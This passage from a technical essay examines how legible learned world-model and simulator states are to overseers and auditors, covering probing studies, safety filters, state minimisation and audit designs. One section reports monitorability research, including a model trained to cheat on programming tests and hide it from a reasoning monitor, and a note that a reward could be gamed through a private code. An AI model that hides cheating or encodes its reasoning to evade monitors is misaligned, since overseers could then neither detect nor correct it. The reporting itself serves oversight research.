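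Liu compared video clips of different human actions, chosen to contrast in the angle of the grasp, the shape of the object or the timing of the motion. In all three comparisons, the mix of symbols differed by more than chance would explain ($p<10^{-4}$), but the differences were small. A symbol carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about which kind of action a clip showed. Liu compares this with the 3 bits that one symbol from a set of eight can carry, but a choice between two kinds of action contains at most 1 bit. If the two kinds are equally common, someone who saw a single symbol could guess the right kind at most 61 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison.

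Liu interprets the overlap as a sign that the model has learned the physics that different actions share. Eight symbols are also very coarse, and converting the encoder's output to them may lose much of what it represents. The clips only approximate changes in physical conditions, since nobody filmed the same action with just the grasp angle changed. The symbols also can't be interpreted until someone works out what each one corresponds to.

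A probe that reads the full vectors recovers more information from the same encoder. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small network could recover a robot arm's movement, rotation and grip from ten encoders. V-JEPA 2 reached an $R^2$ of 0.40 on unseen tasks. Two autoencoders trained only to reproduce still images scored −0.55 and −0.36, although they were among the best at reconstructing images.

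The paper's results don't quite support its subtitle, "Prediction over Reconstruction", which implies that the benefit comes from predicting representations. VideoMAE, which learns to fill in missing pixels in videos, scored 0.46, and a model that generates pixels scored 0.43. Training on moving images may matter more than the choice between pixels and representations. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training target.

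Their controlled experiment is more useful to a designer. They trained V-JEPA 2 further to identify the action that led from one frame to the next, then discarded the part that gave the answers and fitted a new probe. The probe's score rose from 0.46 to 0.86. When they repeated the training with the actions shuffled, so each pair of frames had the wrong action, the score fell to 0.18. Developers can therefore make a state much more useful for answering a particular question by training the model on that question, but training on an irrelevant target can make the state less useful.

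### A hazard the camera could not see

Extra training can't recover a fact that the observations never reveal. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, demonstrated this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and was supposed to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded runs. They then trained a safety filter for each model, a program that takes over when the model predicts that the robot's planned action will end in a violation. The robot's plan was to leave the pan where it was.

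The filter with infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20. Melting wax looks different from solid wax, so the colour images contained some information, but they removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 per cent for infrared images. A probe on the colour images classified 87 per cent of cases correctly, but that score overstates how informative the images were. When safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally, the probe's accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

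Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. Its encoded images contained no more information about overheating than before, which is expected because the camera was the same. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how hot the wax was. Its filter lifted the pan earlier on average than the filter with an infrared camera, and at temperatures that varied almost three times as much.

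The extra sensor therefore improved the robot's behaviour more than the overseer's ability to read the state. An overseer still couldn't read the temperature reliably, but the model could now represent temperature and produce an infrared image as its best guess. Kim and colleagues describe this as turning an unknown unknown into a known unknown. Someone still had to realise that heat mattered and buy the infrared camera for training.

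In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether one was coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. Half of the bottles in its training data had been full, so a model that couldn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones should presumably have predicted a chance closer to 50 per cent. A model with a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

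The researchers compensated by making each filter cautious enough to let through roughly 12 per cent of spills. Both robots then spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the touch-sensing robot poured 60 per cent of the time and the colour-only robot 18 per cent. The colour-only robot was now about as safe as the other, but its filter blocked most harmless pours because the robot's state didn't distinguish them from dangerous ones.

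### Tying coordinates to physical quantities

If designers know which quantities they want to read, they can assign them to particular coordinates from the start. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, attribute the difficulty of reading ordinary states mainly to the way neural networks spread each feature over many numbers. They call a model physically interpretable if a mapping $v$ turns its state $z$ into physical variables and

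$$v\big(\mathrm{dyn}(z)\big)=\mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}\big(v(z)\big).$$

A model passes this test if advancing it by one step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the state first and then applying the laws of physics. The cart with noisy predictions would fail even though probes could read its position perfectly.

In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) built such models for a simulated cart and pole, a lunar lander and a small racing car. Exact labels are often hard to get, so they used intervals. On a track four metres long, a 10 per cent interval is 40 centimetres wide, and its centre can be up to 20 centimetres from the true position. The errors are equally likely to fall on either side, so they largely average out over 60,000 recorded runs, and the network learns to estimate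 the true value. If a sensor always read too far to the left, the network would learn the wrong position.

The models also use known equations of motion and estimate their 4 to 10 unknown constants, such as mass or friction, during training. In tests on predictions up to 30 steps ahead, the best versions had lower errors than two standard sequence models of similar size without physical constraints, though Mao and colleagues present this gain only as curves. Physical coordinates therefore seem to have improved accuracy, at least for systems whose equations the designers already knew.

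To check for a loss of performance, the researchers redrew the images from the models' states and passed them to each system's original controller. With the two-stage version that used discrete codes, the lander's controller chose the right action 91.5 per cent of the time when the labels were exact and 84.5 per cent when they were 10 per cent intervals. For the cart and pole, the figures were 97.2 and 92.5 per cent. Roughly one wrong action in six is a lot for a lander, though Mao and colleagues call the loss minimal. The test also has no unconstrained model, so it measures how much accuracy is lost by using vaguer labels, but not how much is lost by using physical coordinates.

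*PhyLatent* (2026) compares readability directly. It adds physical guidance to the training of LeWM, which raised a probe's $R^2$ for physical variables from 0.74 to 0.87 on a task where a robot handles a cube. With only 1 per cent of the labelled examples, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.61, so the guidance would help most when labels are scarce. The improvement is less surprising because the training used physical targets related to those the probe had to predict. Most of the gain was in variables describing the robot's gripper, and the score for the cube's position rose only modestly.

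### Why surveys call the same states opaque

Two surveys are much more pessimistic than the probing studies. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked 163 systems in *From Generation to Simulation* and found that only six let a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the simulator runs. They describe JEPA states as opaque to any program not trained to read them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that compact models may control a robot efficiently but hide the physical structure people need for inspection and safety-critical use.

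The surveys' judgements are compatible with Zhang's results. They concern whether a simulator comes with a way to look up variables in its state, while Zhang shows that someone who already has thousands of correct answers can build one for a few variables. For Atari games, those answers can be read from the game's memory. The developers of a simulator trained on street videos would have to label scenes by hand or collect data with extra sensors, and until somebody does this, an overseer can't read the state.

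The probing studies also used convenient variables. The position of a ball or a gripper is visible in the image and usually matters to the task, so it is useful for a simulator to track. Overseers will also ask about things that are rare, small or irrelevant to the reward, and the high scores for balls and paddles are weak evidence of how well probes would recover those. None of the studies had people answer questions from a state within a time limit.

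### Does a smaller state read worse?

Testing whether compression itself harms legibility would require comparing simulators that predict equally well but have states of different sizes, and none of the probing studies described so far does this. The study of DIAMOND comes closest, because different parts of its network compress the image to different degrees. In Breakout, the ball's horizontal position was easiest to recover with a weighted sum at the network's narrowest point. One later layer scored −0.27 with a weighted sum but 0.91 with a small neural network, so it still contained the position, but in a form that a weighted sum could not recover. Compression seems to have made the position easier to read in this case, but the difference almost vanished in Pong, and these are layers of one network rather than alternative states.

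*State of Mind* (2026) studies a model of brain activity whose state has 2,048 numbers. Probes limited to the 100 or so most important directions in that state keep 90 per cent of their score, which shows that the useful information is concentrated. The study reduced only the probes' input and left the model unchanged, so it does not show how a model trained with a state of only 100 numbers would arrange that information.

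One study does vary the size of the state. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, trained networks on videos of a simulated pendulum to summarise a few frames in a handful of numbers that predict the summary of the next few. A pendulum's motion depends on two quantities, its angle $\theta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. With two numbers and no labels, the network arranged the pendulum's states in a ring. Apart from a rotation or reflection and some distortion, the numbers were

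$$z_1=(\omega+c)\cos\theta,\qquad z_2=(\omega+c)\sin\theta,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The direction from the centre of the ring gives the angle, and the distance from the centre gives the angular velocity.

This state is as small as it can be, and anyone who plots it can learn to read it in a few minutes. But each number on its own mixes both quantities, and recovering the angular velocity requires a square root:

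$$\omega=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}-c.$$

No weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$ can do that. With a third number, the network could store $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$ separately, and a weighted sum could read each one. This may be why simple probes read an eight-number version at least as well as the two-number version. A person might still prefer two numbers, because nobody can plot eight at once. So even for a pendulum, which state is more legible depends on the reader's tools.

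The experiment tests only the mildest kind of compression. The pendulum's two variables both matter to its motion, and the camera reveals both, so keeping what helps prediction never meant dropping something that only an overseer would need. The experiment also has no agent taking actions.

A fuller test could start from the version of IRIS that Zhang studied, which describes each frame with 16 symbols from a list of 512, or 144 bits. Researchers could train versions with half or twice as many symbols, keep those that predict the game equally well, and probe each with the same number of labelled frames. They would need several training runs at each size, because readability also changes for reasons other than size. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) changed only how LeWM spreads out its states, which made positions easier to read with a weighted sum and a block's angle slightly harder. *Fast LeWorldModel*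 (2026) and *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) each changed the training target, which made some quantities harder to read with a weighted sum but easier with a small neural network. The test should also include an object that is visible but has no effect on the game, because a simulator short of space would probably drop it first.

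## What legibility costs in memory and compute

An overseer may want a simulator to track something that makes no difference to the agent. Designers can calculate exactly how much extra memory this takes, but they need experiments to find out how much computing time and human effort it adds and how much it reduces accuracy. Most published comparisons involve models that also differ in other ways.

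### The extra memory

Suppose a designer has a detailed simulator that records everything the overseer might ask about, and shrinks it by merging states. Let $M$ be the state of the smallest version that gives the agent the same observations as before, and let $L$ be the state of the smallest version that also answers the overseer's questions. $L$ must reproduce the same observations, so it keeps every distinction that $M$ keeps, and anyone who knows $L$ can work out $M$. Knowing both is then worth no more than knowing $L$:

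$$H(L)=H(L,M)=H(M)+H(L\mid M).$$

The extra memory is therefore

$$H(L)-H(M)=H(L\mid M),$$

the average number of bits that someone who already has $M$ would still need to work out $L$. If the agent's observations depend on everything the overseer asks about, this is zero.

In the deck of 13 cards, the robot's observations depend only on the order of the colours, which takes 10.7 bits when all card orders are equally likely. An overseer who wants the position of every card needs 32.5 bits, about three times as much. One who wants to find only the ace of hearts needs $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits on top of the 10.7, because the ace can be in any of the six red positions.

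Suppose each cell in the ten-cell warehouse corridor is equally likely to be empty, hold a pallet or hold a person, and nothing moves. The contents take $10\log_2 3=15.85$ bits, and the pattern of blocked cells takes 9.18 bits. The difference is one bit for each blocked cell, which records whether it holds a pallet or a person, and on average two thirds of the cells are blocked. Both figures leave out the robot's position, which would add the same amount to each.

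| What the overseer asks | Bits in $M$ | Bits in $L$ | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position of every card | 10.7 | 32.5 | 21.8 |
| The position of the ace of hearts | 10.7 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| What is in each cell, with people as common as pallets | 9.18 | 15.85 | 6.67 |
| What is in each cell, with a person in one blocked cell in 20 | 9.18 | 11.09 | 1.91 |

Recording rare hazards takes few bits on average because there is usually nothing to write down. But the last row is an average, and a fixed-length record must have room for the rarest case, so it would need 16 bits instead of 10 no matter how rarely people appeared.

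The formula measures whether the answers are in the state, but not whether anyone can read them, since a designer could store $L$ under random numbers. A readable format need not take much more memory. In the corridor where people are rare, the simulator could add a list of the cells that hold people. Each cell number would take four bits, and one bit before each possible entry would show whether the list continues. The list would take 2.7 bits on average, compared with a minimum of 1.9.

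The formula also applies only when both versions come from merging the states of the same simulator. It doesn't cover a switch from the office printer's predictive model to its two-state simulator, which saves memory and gives the overseer a better answer.

### Working out what to keep

A designer can find $L$ with partition refinement, a procedure that sorts states into classes and keeps splitting them:

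1. Put two states in the same class if every question on the overseer's list has the same answer in both.
2. For every action $a$, observation $y$ and class $C$, work out each state's probability of producing $y$ and moving into $C$, which is $\sum_{s'\in C}p(y,s'\mid s,a)$. Split any class whose members differ.
3. Repeat the second step with the new classes until nothing splits.

The procedure separates two states only when the requirements force it to, so it ends with the fewest classes that meet them. If all states start in one class, only the agent's observations force splits, and the result is $M$.

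Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that can start from any grouping of states and refines it into the coarsest stable grouping that keeps the starting groups separate. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) describes the same guarantee for a related class of systems. In *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions* (2021), the starting groups can come from labels attached to the states. None of these methods is specific to overseers, but an overseer's answers can serve as those labels.

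Suppose the overseer of the corridor asks only whether the robot has touched a person. The procedure starts with two classes, "yes" and "no". It then checks what happens when the robot lowers its arm into each cell. From a "no" state, an empty cell reads as clear, a pallet reads as blocked, and a person reads as blocked and changes the answer to "yes". All three differ, so the first round separates all 59,049 configurations in the "no" class. In the "yes" class the answer can't change, so only the sensor readings matter. The procedure finds 1,023 patterns there with at least one blocked cell, and the second round doesn't split any class further.

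The simulator therefore needs 60,072 states for a question with two possible answers. The answer is known to be "no" at the start of the test, but the simulator already needs the extra 6.67 bits to record which contacts would change it. If a designer only added a yes-or-no field to the 1,024 patterns, the simulator could not update that field correctly.

The simulator can answer this question without extra memory at the start by waiting until the robot first touches a blocked cell and only then deciding at random, with the right odds, whether the cell holds a person. It then has to remember which cells it has settled. The overseer gets a correctly distributed answer about contacts, but can't ask beforehand who is in danger or count the people the robot narrowly missed.

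Published algorithms need some care because they were usually designed for other uses. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) uses a definition that ignores the names of actions, so two states can match even if a red button opens the door in one and a green button opens it in the other. This is fine for checking whether somebody could open the door, but an agent that presses the red button would get different results in the two states, so a simulator has to compare the same action in both.

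The algorithm is fast for the number of states it handles. After a class splits, it uses every piece except the largest to look for further splits. Each of these pieces is at most half the size of the original class, so each state is involved in at most about $\log_2 n$ of these checks, where $n$ is the number of states, or about 16 for the corridor's 59,049 configurations. Mohagheghi and Salehi made the algorithm about ten times faster on average by choosing the order of the checks and replacing a sorting step.

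But the program still has to go through every transition in the model. In the deck of cards, a shuffle can turn any of the 6.2 billion orders into any other, which makes about $3.9\times10^{19}$ transitions. A designer doesn't need to list them, because a short argument about swapping cards of the same colour gives the answer. Dean and Givan's algorithm is meant to avoid such lists by working with a description of how each variable changes.

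A designer who doesn't have enough memory or compute for all of $L$ can accept some error. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) merges states only if their labels match exactly, but lets the probabilities of what happens next differ by up to a set amount. If the labels are the overseer's answers, the overseer would still get a correct answer to every question about the situation the state represents. But small errors in each step can add up over a long test, so the simulator might end up in the wrong situation.

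### Costs other than memory

For many simulators, memory will be the smallest part of the overhead that legibility adds. A corridor of a million cells, with people and pallets equally common, would need about 667,000 extra bits, or 83 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs need.

Making the state legible can also require more computing, both to train the simulator and to run each simulated step. A legible state may predict less accurately, and overseers need time to read it. Designers can often reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. For example, a program that summarises a long record uses computing time to save reading time.

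Proving something about all possible tests takes far more computation than running one test. A test holds one state at a time, so recording who is in the corridor adds six bits to a fixed-length record. A proof that checks every state separately has to cover 59,049 configurations instead of 1,024, which is about 58 times the work. Each further yes-or-no fact adds one bit to the record but can double the number of states to check, a problem verification researchers call the state space explosion. It would affect the kind of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want much more than it affects Waymo's simulated drives.

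### Planning with a video model

Overseers can inspect the images that some models predict, but these models may be slow. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a large difference in planning speed for a robot arm. At each step, a planner proposes many possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and narrows the search towards those whose results most resemble a picture of the goal. Planning took 16 seconds per action with a version of V-JEPA 2 that had learned the effects of the robot's actions, and 4 minutes with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else takes 18 actions, so planning alone would take under five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

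The planner also tried 800 candidates per round with V-JEPA 2, compared with 80 for the other model, so V-JEPA 2 was about 150 times faster per candidate. Both models ran on the same type of graphics card, and V-JEPA 2 did better at every skill in the comparison.

However, these figures don't measure how much extra compute a visible state takes. The part of V-JEPA 2 that makes the predictions has about 300 million parameters, while Cosmos has 7 billion and is also a diffusion model, which builds each prediction by removing noise in repeated passes. Most importantly, the planner compared predictions with the goal in each model's own latent space, so it didn't need finished pictures from either. To isolate the compute used for pictures, researchers would have to time one model with its picture-drawing part on and off.

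An overseer also does not need to see every candidate. The planner considers 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 before each movement, and the robot carries out one. Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds per candidate. If V-JEPA 2 took as long to produce a picture of the chosen movement, planning time would rise by 2 per cent. Someone would first have to train a network to draw the picture, which could show only the information kept in the state.

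Predicting images may also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of robot manipulation that a model that predicts pixels may use up capacity on texture and lighting.

Readable simulators may be rare mainly because few researchers have tried to build them. Wang and colleagues, whose survey found only six systems with queryable states, also sorted 200 papers by their main contributions. They listed control over the simulation as a main contribution of 62.5 per cent of the papers, and feedback about its state as one of 22.5 per cent. The shortage of readable states is therefore weak evidence that they require a lot of memory or compute.

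### Training a network to be readable

The memory and compute needed for legibility are much clearer for weight-sparse transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

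The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, and called what remained a circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The researchers examined three circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day each.

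Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros don't fit this pattern. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the penalty, but argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't remove it, because such chips would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

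Gao and colleagues interpreted a circuit in a sparse model that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, which it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit of a sparse model by studying one and running an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with translations between the two at each layer, but their results with this method are preliminary.

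It is hard to say what this implies for simulators, because the study made a network's computation easier to follow, which is different from making its state easier to read. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a stand-in for how well people understand a circuit. The tasks were also very simple. An overseer who only wants to know where people are standing shouldn't need anything close to 100 times the compute.

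### Replacing the state with something readable

Researchers can also leave a trained model as it is and replace part of its internal activity with a readable approximation, but this makes the model less accurate. In 2024, OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activity through a sparse autoencoder, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

That figure is now mostly of historical interest. Tigges and colleagues' study of single neurons needed no such replacement. Switching off most of the activations barely raised the prediction error. The two results aren't directly comparable, because large models often need a lot of extra training to reduce their error even slightly.

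In a more recent experiment, legibility carried almost no penalty. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied a Google language model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 steps. Between steps, the model carries forward the draft and a vector for each position in it. People can read the draft but not the vectors.

Each vector mixes the vectors for all the tokens that might go in that position, weighted by their probabilities. Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens and set all the others equal to one another. In another version, they kept only probabilities of at least 3 per cent. In both versions, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, without retraining.

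This resembles what an overseer would want from a learned simulator, because the state that the model carries from step to step became readable without a measurable loss of performance. The restricted state is easier to read than the original and also contains less information. Engels and colleagues measure the benefit by opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation between points that people can read. If nobody can read what passes between steps, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. If the restricted state counts as readable, the figure is 1.1 times.

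It is less certain that this counts as readable. Most tokens above the 3 per cent threshold were the final choice for that position or a neighbouring one, or a similar token. Lists of eight included many arbitrary tokens, because the model was often nearly certain of one and still had to fill the other seven places. The result also depends on the model's design, which pulls the vectors towards those of real words, whereas a video simulator has no vocabulary to pull its state towards. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or extensive training that rewards only final results, could make the vectors much harder to read.

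### The price of readable reasoning

Language models that reason in writing provide the most direct measurements, because developers often train them to write less to save money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write less and measured how well a reader could still follow its reasoning. They combined Emmons and colleagues' scores for legibility and coverage into one score out of 4. On a set of hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

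Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative about its answers. The model attempted each question several times, and an attempt earned a reward if its answer was more likely given its own reasoning than it was, on average, given the reasoning from all the attempts. A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the researchers also penalised it for changing how it got from a given piece of reasoning to an answer.

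| Questions | Share of the lost score recovered | Share of the savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad knowledge | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, giving up a fifth of the savings recovered more than half of the loss. The result was worse in mathematics, where giving up 27.5 per cent of the savings recovered only 23.6 per cent of the loss. Sending a quarter of the questions to the original model and the rest to the shortened one would probably do about as well. All the scores are close to the maximum and come from a language model, so it is unclear how much difference a human overseer would notice.

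Extra length alone does very little to help a monitor. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. After the new training, it caught 37.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. When they instead rewarded the model for writing more, its reasoning became about as long as it had with the new training, but the monitor caught just 3.9 per cent of the cheating.

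OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute in total. This is compatible with the cheating experiment if longer reasoning helps monitoring mainly when a model has to write out work that a larger model would do internally.

### Whether the price rises with scale

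In the corridor, the extra memory needed for legibility grows in proportion to the size of the environment. Recording who is present adds two thirds of a bit per cell, or 73 per cent of what the robot's observations require, whether the corridor has ten cells or a million. That percentage depends on how much of the world the agent can perceive. If the robot gets a camera that can tell people from pallets, the simulator has to store that distinction anyway, and the extra memory falls to zero. If the overseer also asks about cells that the robot can't reach, each one adds 1.58 bits to $L$ and nothing to $M$. Legible states should therefore need proportionally less extra memory as agents become more capable and get better sensors, unless overseers' questions expand even faster.

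The evidence from trained networks is mixed. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their sparse models but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they haven't scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. DiffusionGemma is far larger, with 26 billion parameters, yet researchers could make its state more readable with almost no penalty. That comparison suggests the method and the model's design matter more than size.

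Ordinary training sometimes makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor without added effort. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, to solve problems that a program could check. They planted hints that could change a model's answers and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when a hint had done so. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced ones that it clears. Depending on the training data, the average score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 in the first 300 training steps. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a drop of 0.04 to a rise of 0.09.

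Better problem-solving didn't reliably improve monitorability, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. The choice of training data mattered more. After the models had trained on other problems, another 600 steps of training on following instructions raised the larger model's best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. Xiong and colleagues link these gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the question. They didn't find that the models relied more on their written reasoning, so a higher score may not mean that this reasoning describes more accurately how a model reached its answer.

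Barez and colleagues expect the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them to widen as models grow. The clearest support is that there was about 20 times as much to read for the largest Gemma 3 model as for the smallest. Leaving that reading to other models uses compute instead of human time, but overseers then have to decide how far to trust those models.

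## How auditors can work with compressed states

No single kind of state is best for answering all of an auditor's questions. If a simulated warehouse run ends with the robot's arm resting on something, the auditor will want to know what the arm is touching. They may also ask what led to the contact, whether a different action would have prevented it, and whether a real warehouse would have behaved the same way.

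To tell what the arm is touching, the auditor needs a state that specifies whether each object is a person or a pallet, and a way to read that information from the state. A predictive state can only give the probability that an object is one or the other.

To find out what a different action would have led to, the auditor restores a saved state and reruns the simulator from there with the new action. The model has to cover that action, which a support-restricted model may not, and it must already have settled the relevant hidden facts. Suppose a cup is behind one of two cupboard doors, with equal odds, and the robot can open only one door before someone hides the cup again. One simulator stores where the cup is. A smaller one stores nothing and tosses a coin whenever the robot opens a door. The robot finds the cup half the time with either simulator, so their interfaces are identical. But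 if the robot opened the left-hand door and found nothing, the cup must have been behind the right-hand one. When the auditor reruns that moment with the right-hand door, the simulator that stored the location always produces the cup, while the coin-tossing one produces it only half the time.

Rosas and colleagues describe an extreme design, called Sunef ("Funes" backwards), that can answer every what-if question. Before the test starts, it draws the observation that would follow each possible sequence of actions. With two possible actions at each step, a 20-step test requires 2,097,150 observations. The answers can still be wrong about the situation being simulated. Sunef draws alternative branches independently, so if a cup is behind one of two doors, it would put a cup behind both a quarter of the time. The robot could never notice, because it opens only one door. An interface therefore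 doesn't determine what would have happened under other actions, and a designer who wants reliable answers has to keep a state that represents the actual situation.

An auditor who checks a simulator against reality faces a similar limit. The auditor can compare only observations, so both cupboard simulators would pass. A state made of forecasts is easier to check, because the auditor can test each forecast. To check a hidden variable, such as the temperature of a hob, the auditor needs a sensor that the robot doesn't have.

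### Running a simulator backwards

Causes are harder to trace because a simulator computes each state from the one before. Its rule $\kappa(y,s'\mid a,s)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ produces observation $y$ and leads to state $s'$. Rosas and colleagues call a simulator reversible if it also has a rule $\kappa^R(y,s\mid a,s')$ for stepping back from $s'$ to $s$, and both rules give every run the same probability. An auditor can then start from a bad final state and generate histories that lead to it:

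$$p(s_0,\dots,s_t,y_0,\dots,y_t\mid a_0,\dots,a_t,s_{t+1})=\prod_{\tau=0}^{t}\kappa^R(y_\tau,s_\tau\mid a_\tau,s_{\tau+1}).$$

If one run in 10,000 ends with the arm on a person, an auditor who runs the simulator forwards gets about one example per 10,000 runs, while every backward run provides one. The auditor can compare these histories to look for points after which the accident was hard to avoid. But the formula takes the actions as given, and a robot that reacts to what it sees would have chosen those actions only after certain observations. The auditor should therefore give less weight to histories in which the robot would probably have acted differently.

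Rosas and colleagues prove that a simulator is reversible exactly when, at every step,

$$p(s_\tau\mid s_{\tau+1},a_0,\dots,a_T)=p(s_\tau\mid s_{\tau+1},a_\tau).$$

Given the later state and the action that led to it, the other actions must add no information about the earlier state. A simulator meets this condition if it has no actions, or if the later state and the action determine the earlier state.

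A hob with a single button that toggles it on and off meets the condition. If the robot has just pressed the button and the hob is now off, it must have been on. A hob with separate "on" and "off" buttons doesn't meet the condition, because pressing "off" leaves the hob off whether or not it was on before. Only the previous press shows whether it was on. Suppose the robot presses one of the two buttons at every step and sees whether the hob is glowing before each press. A simulator running backwards would have to produce the glow before it reached the press that caused it. Rosas and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, a "delay channel" whose output repeats the previous action.

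This failure matters less than it seems, because Rosas and colleagues also show that anyone with the complete list of actions can run any transducer backwards. Test logs nearly always include the actions, so for the hob, the auditor can look up the earlier press. The calculation can be much harder for a large simulator, because the auditor has to calculate the probability of each state at each step instead of applying one fixed rule.

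Rosas and colleagues say that shuffling makes the deck of 13 cards irreversible, which is true if the deck starts in a known order. If it starts in random order, every order is equally likely before a shuffle, whatever the robot did earlier. The condition then holds for the order of the cards and for the 1,716 colour orders. But it fails for the 3,431 predictive states, because after a shuffle that turns up a red card, the previous predictive state depends on how many cards the robot had moved since the shuffle before that. So compressing the deck into predictive states removes the ability to run it backwards step by step, while the smaller set of colour orders keeps it.

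Running a simulator backwards doesn't necessarily recover what happened in a particular run. When the simulator reverses a shuffle, it draws one of 6.2 billion card orders at random, almost certainly not the real one. An auditor who needs the real order must save it before the shuffle.

### Working out causes from the log

If nobody saved the earlier states, the auditor can still estimate them from the log. A retrodictive belief is a probability distribution over an earlier hidden state, given everything the agent did and observed from then on:

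$$r_t(s_0)=p(s_0\mid a_0,\dots,a_t,y_0,\dots,y_t).$$

Rosas and colleagues calculate it from a table of the joint odds of the starting state and the current state. The office printer shows how this works. Half of the jobs sent to a full tray leave it low, and half of those sent to a low tray fail. Suppose the tray is equally likely to be full or low at nine o'clock, and the next two jobs print. The table is then:

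| | Full at nine | Low at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Full now | 1/4 | 0 |
| Low now | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Summing the rows gives the predictive belief, a 3/4 probability that the tray is low now. Summing the columns gives the retrodictive belief, a 1/4 probability that it was already low at nine.

Now the third job fails, and someone asks why. The tray must have been low just before the failure. It could have been low since nine, or the first or second job could have left it low. These three histories are equally likely, so the auditor can assign each a probability of one third.

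An auditor couldn't use the smallest predictive state to find out what led to a failure. The tray has just been refilled after any failure, so the state is the same whatever came before. To compute retrodictive beliefs, the auditor needs the log and the rules of the more detailed simulator. Rosas and colleagues add that retrodictive beliefs, unlike predictive ones, can't always replace a simulator's state and reproduce its interface, so they are suited to analyzing the test rather than running it.

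Retrodiction also can't recover facts that didn't affect the log, such as which blocked cells in a corridor hold people when nothing there moves.

### Four ways to keep a record

A designer who expects audits can choose between four designs, or combine them:

| Design | What an auditor can see | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a full readable state | Everything on the designer's list, at every step | Defining each variable, and some extra memory | The list omits something, or a variable doesn't match its name |
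| Run a compact state and decode it on demand | Whatever the state contains and the decoder can find | Labelled examples for the decoder | A plausible wrong answer |
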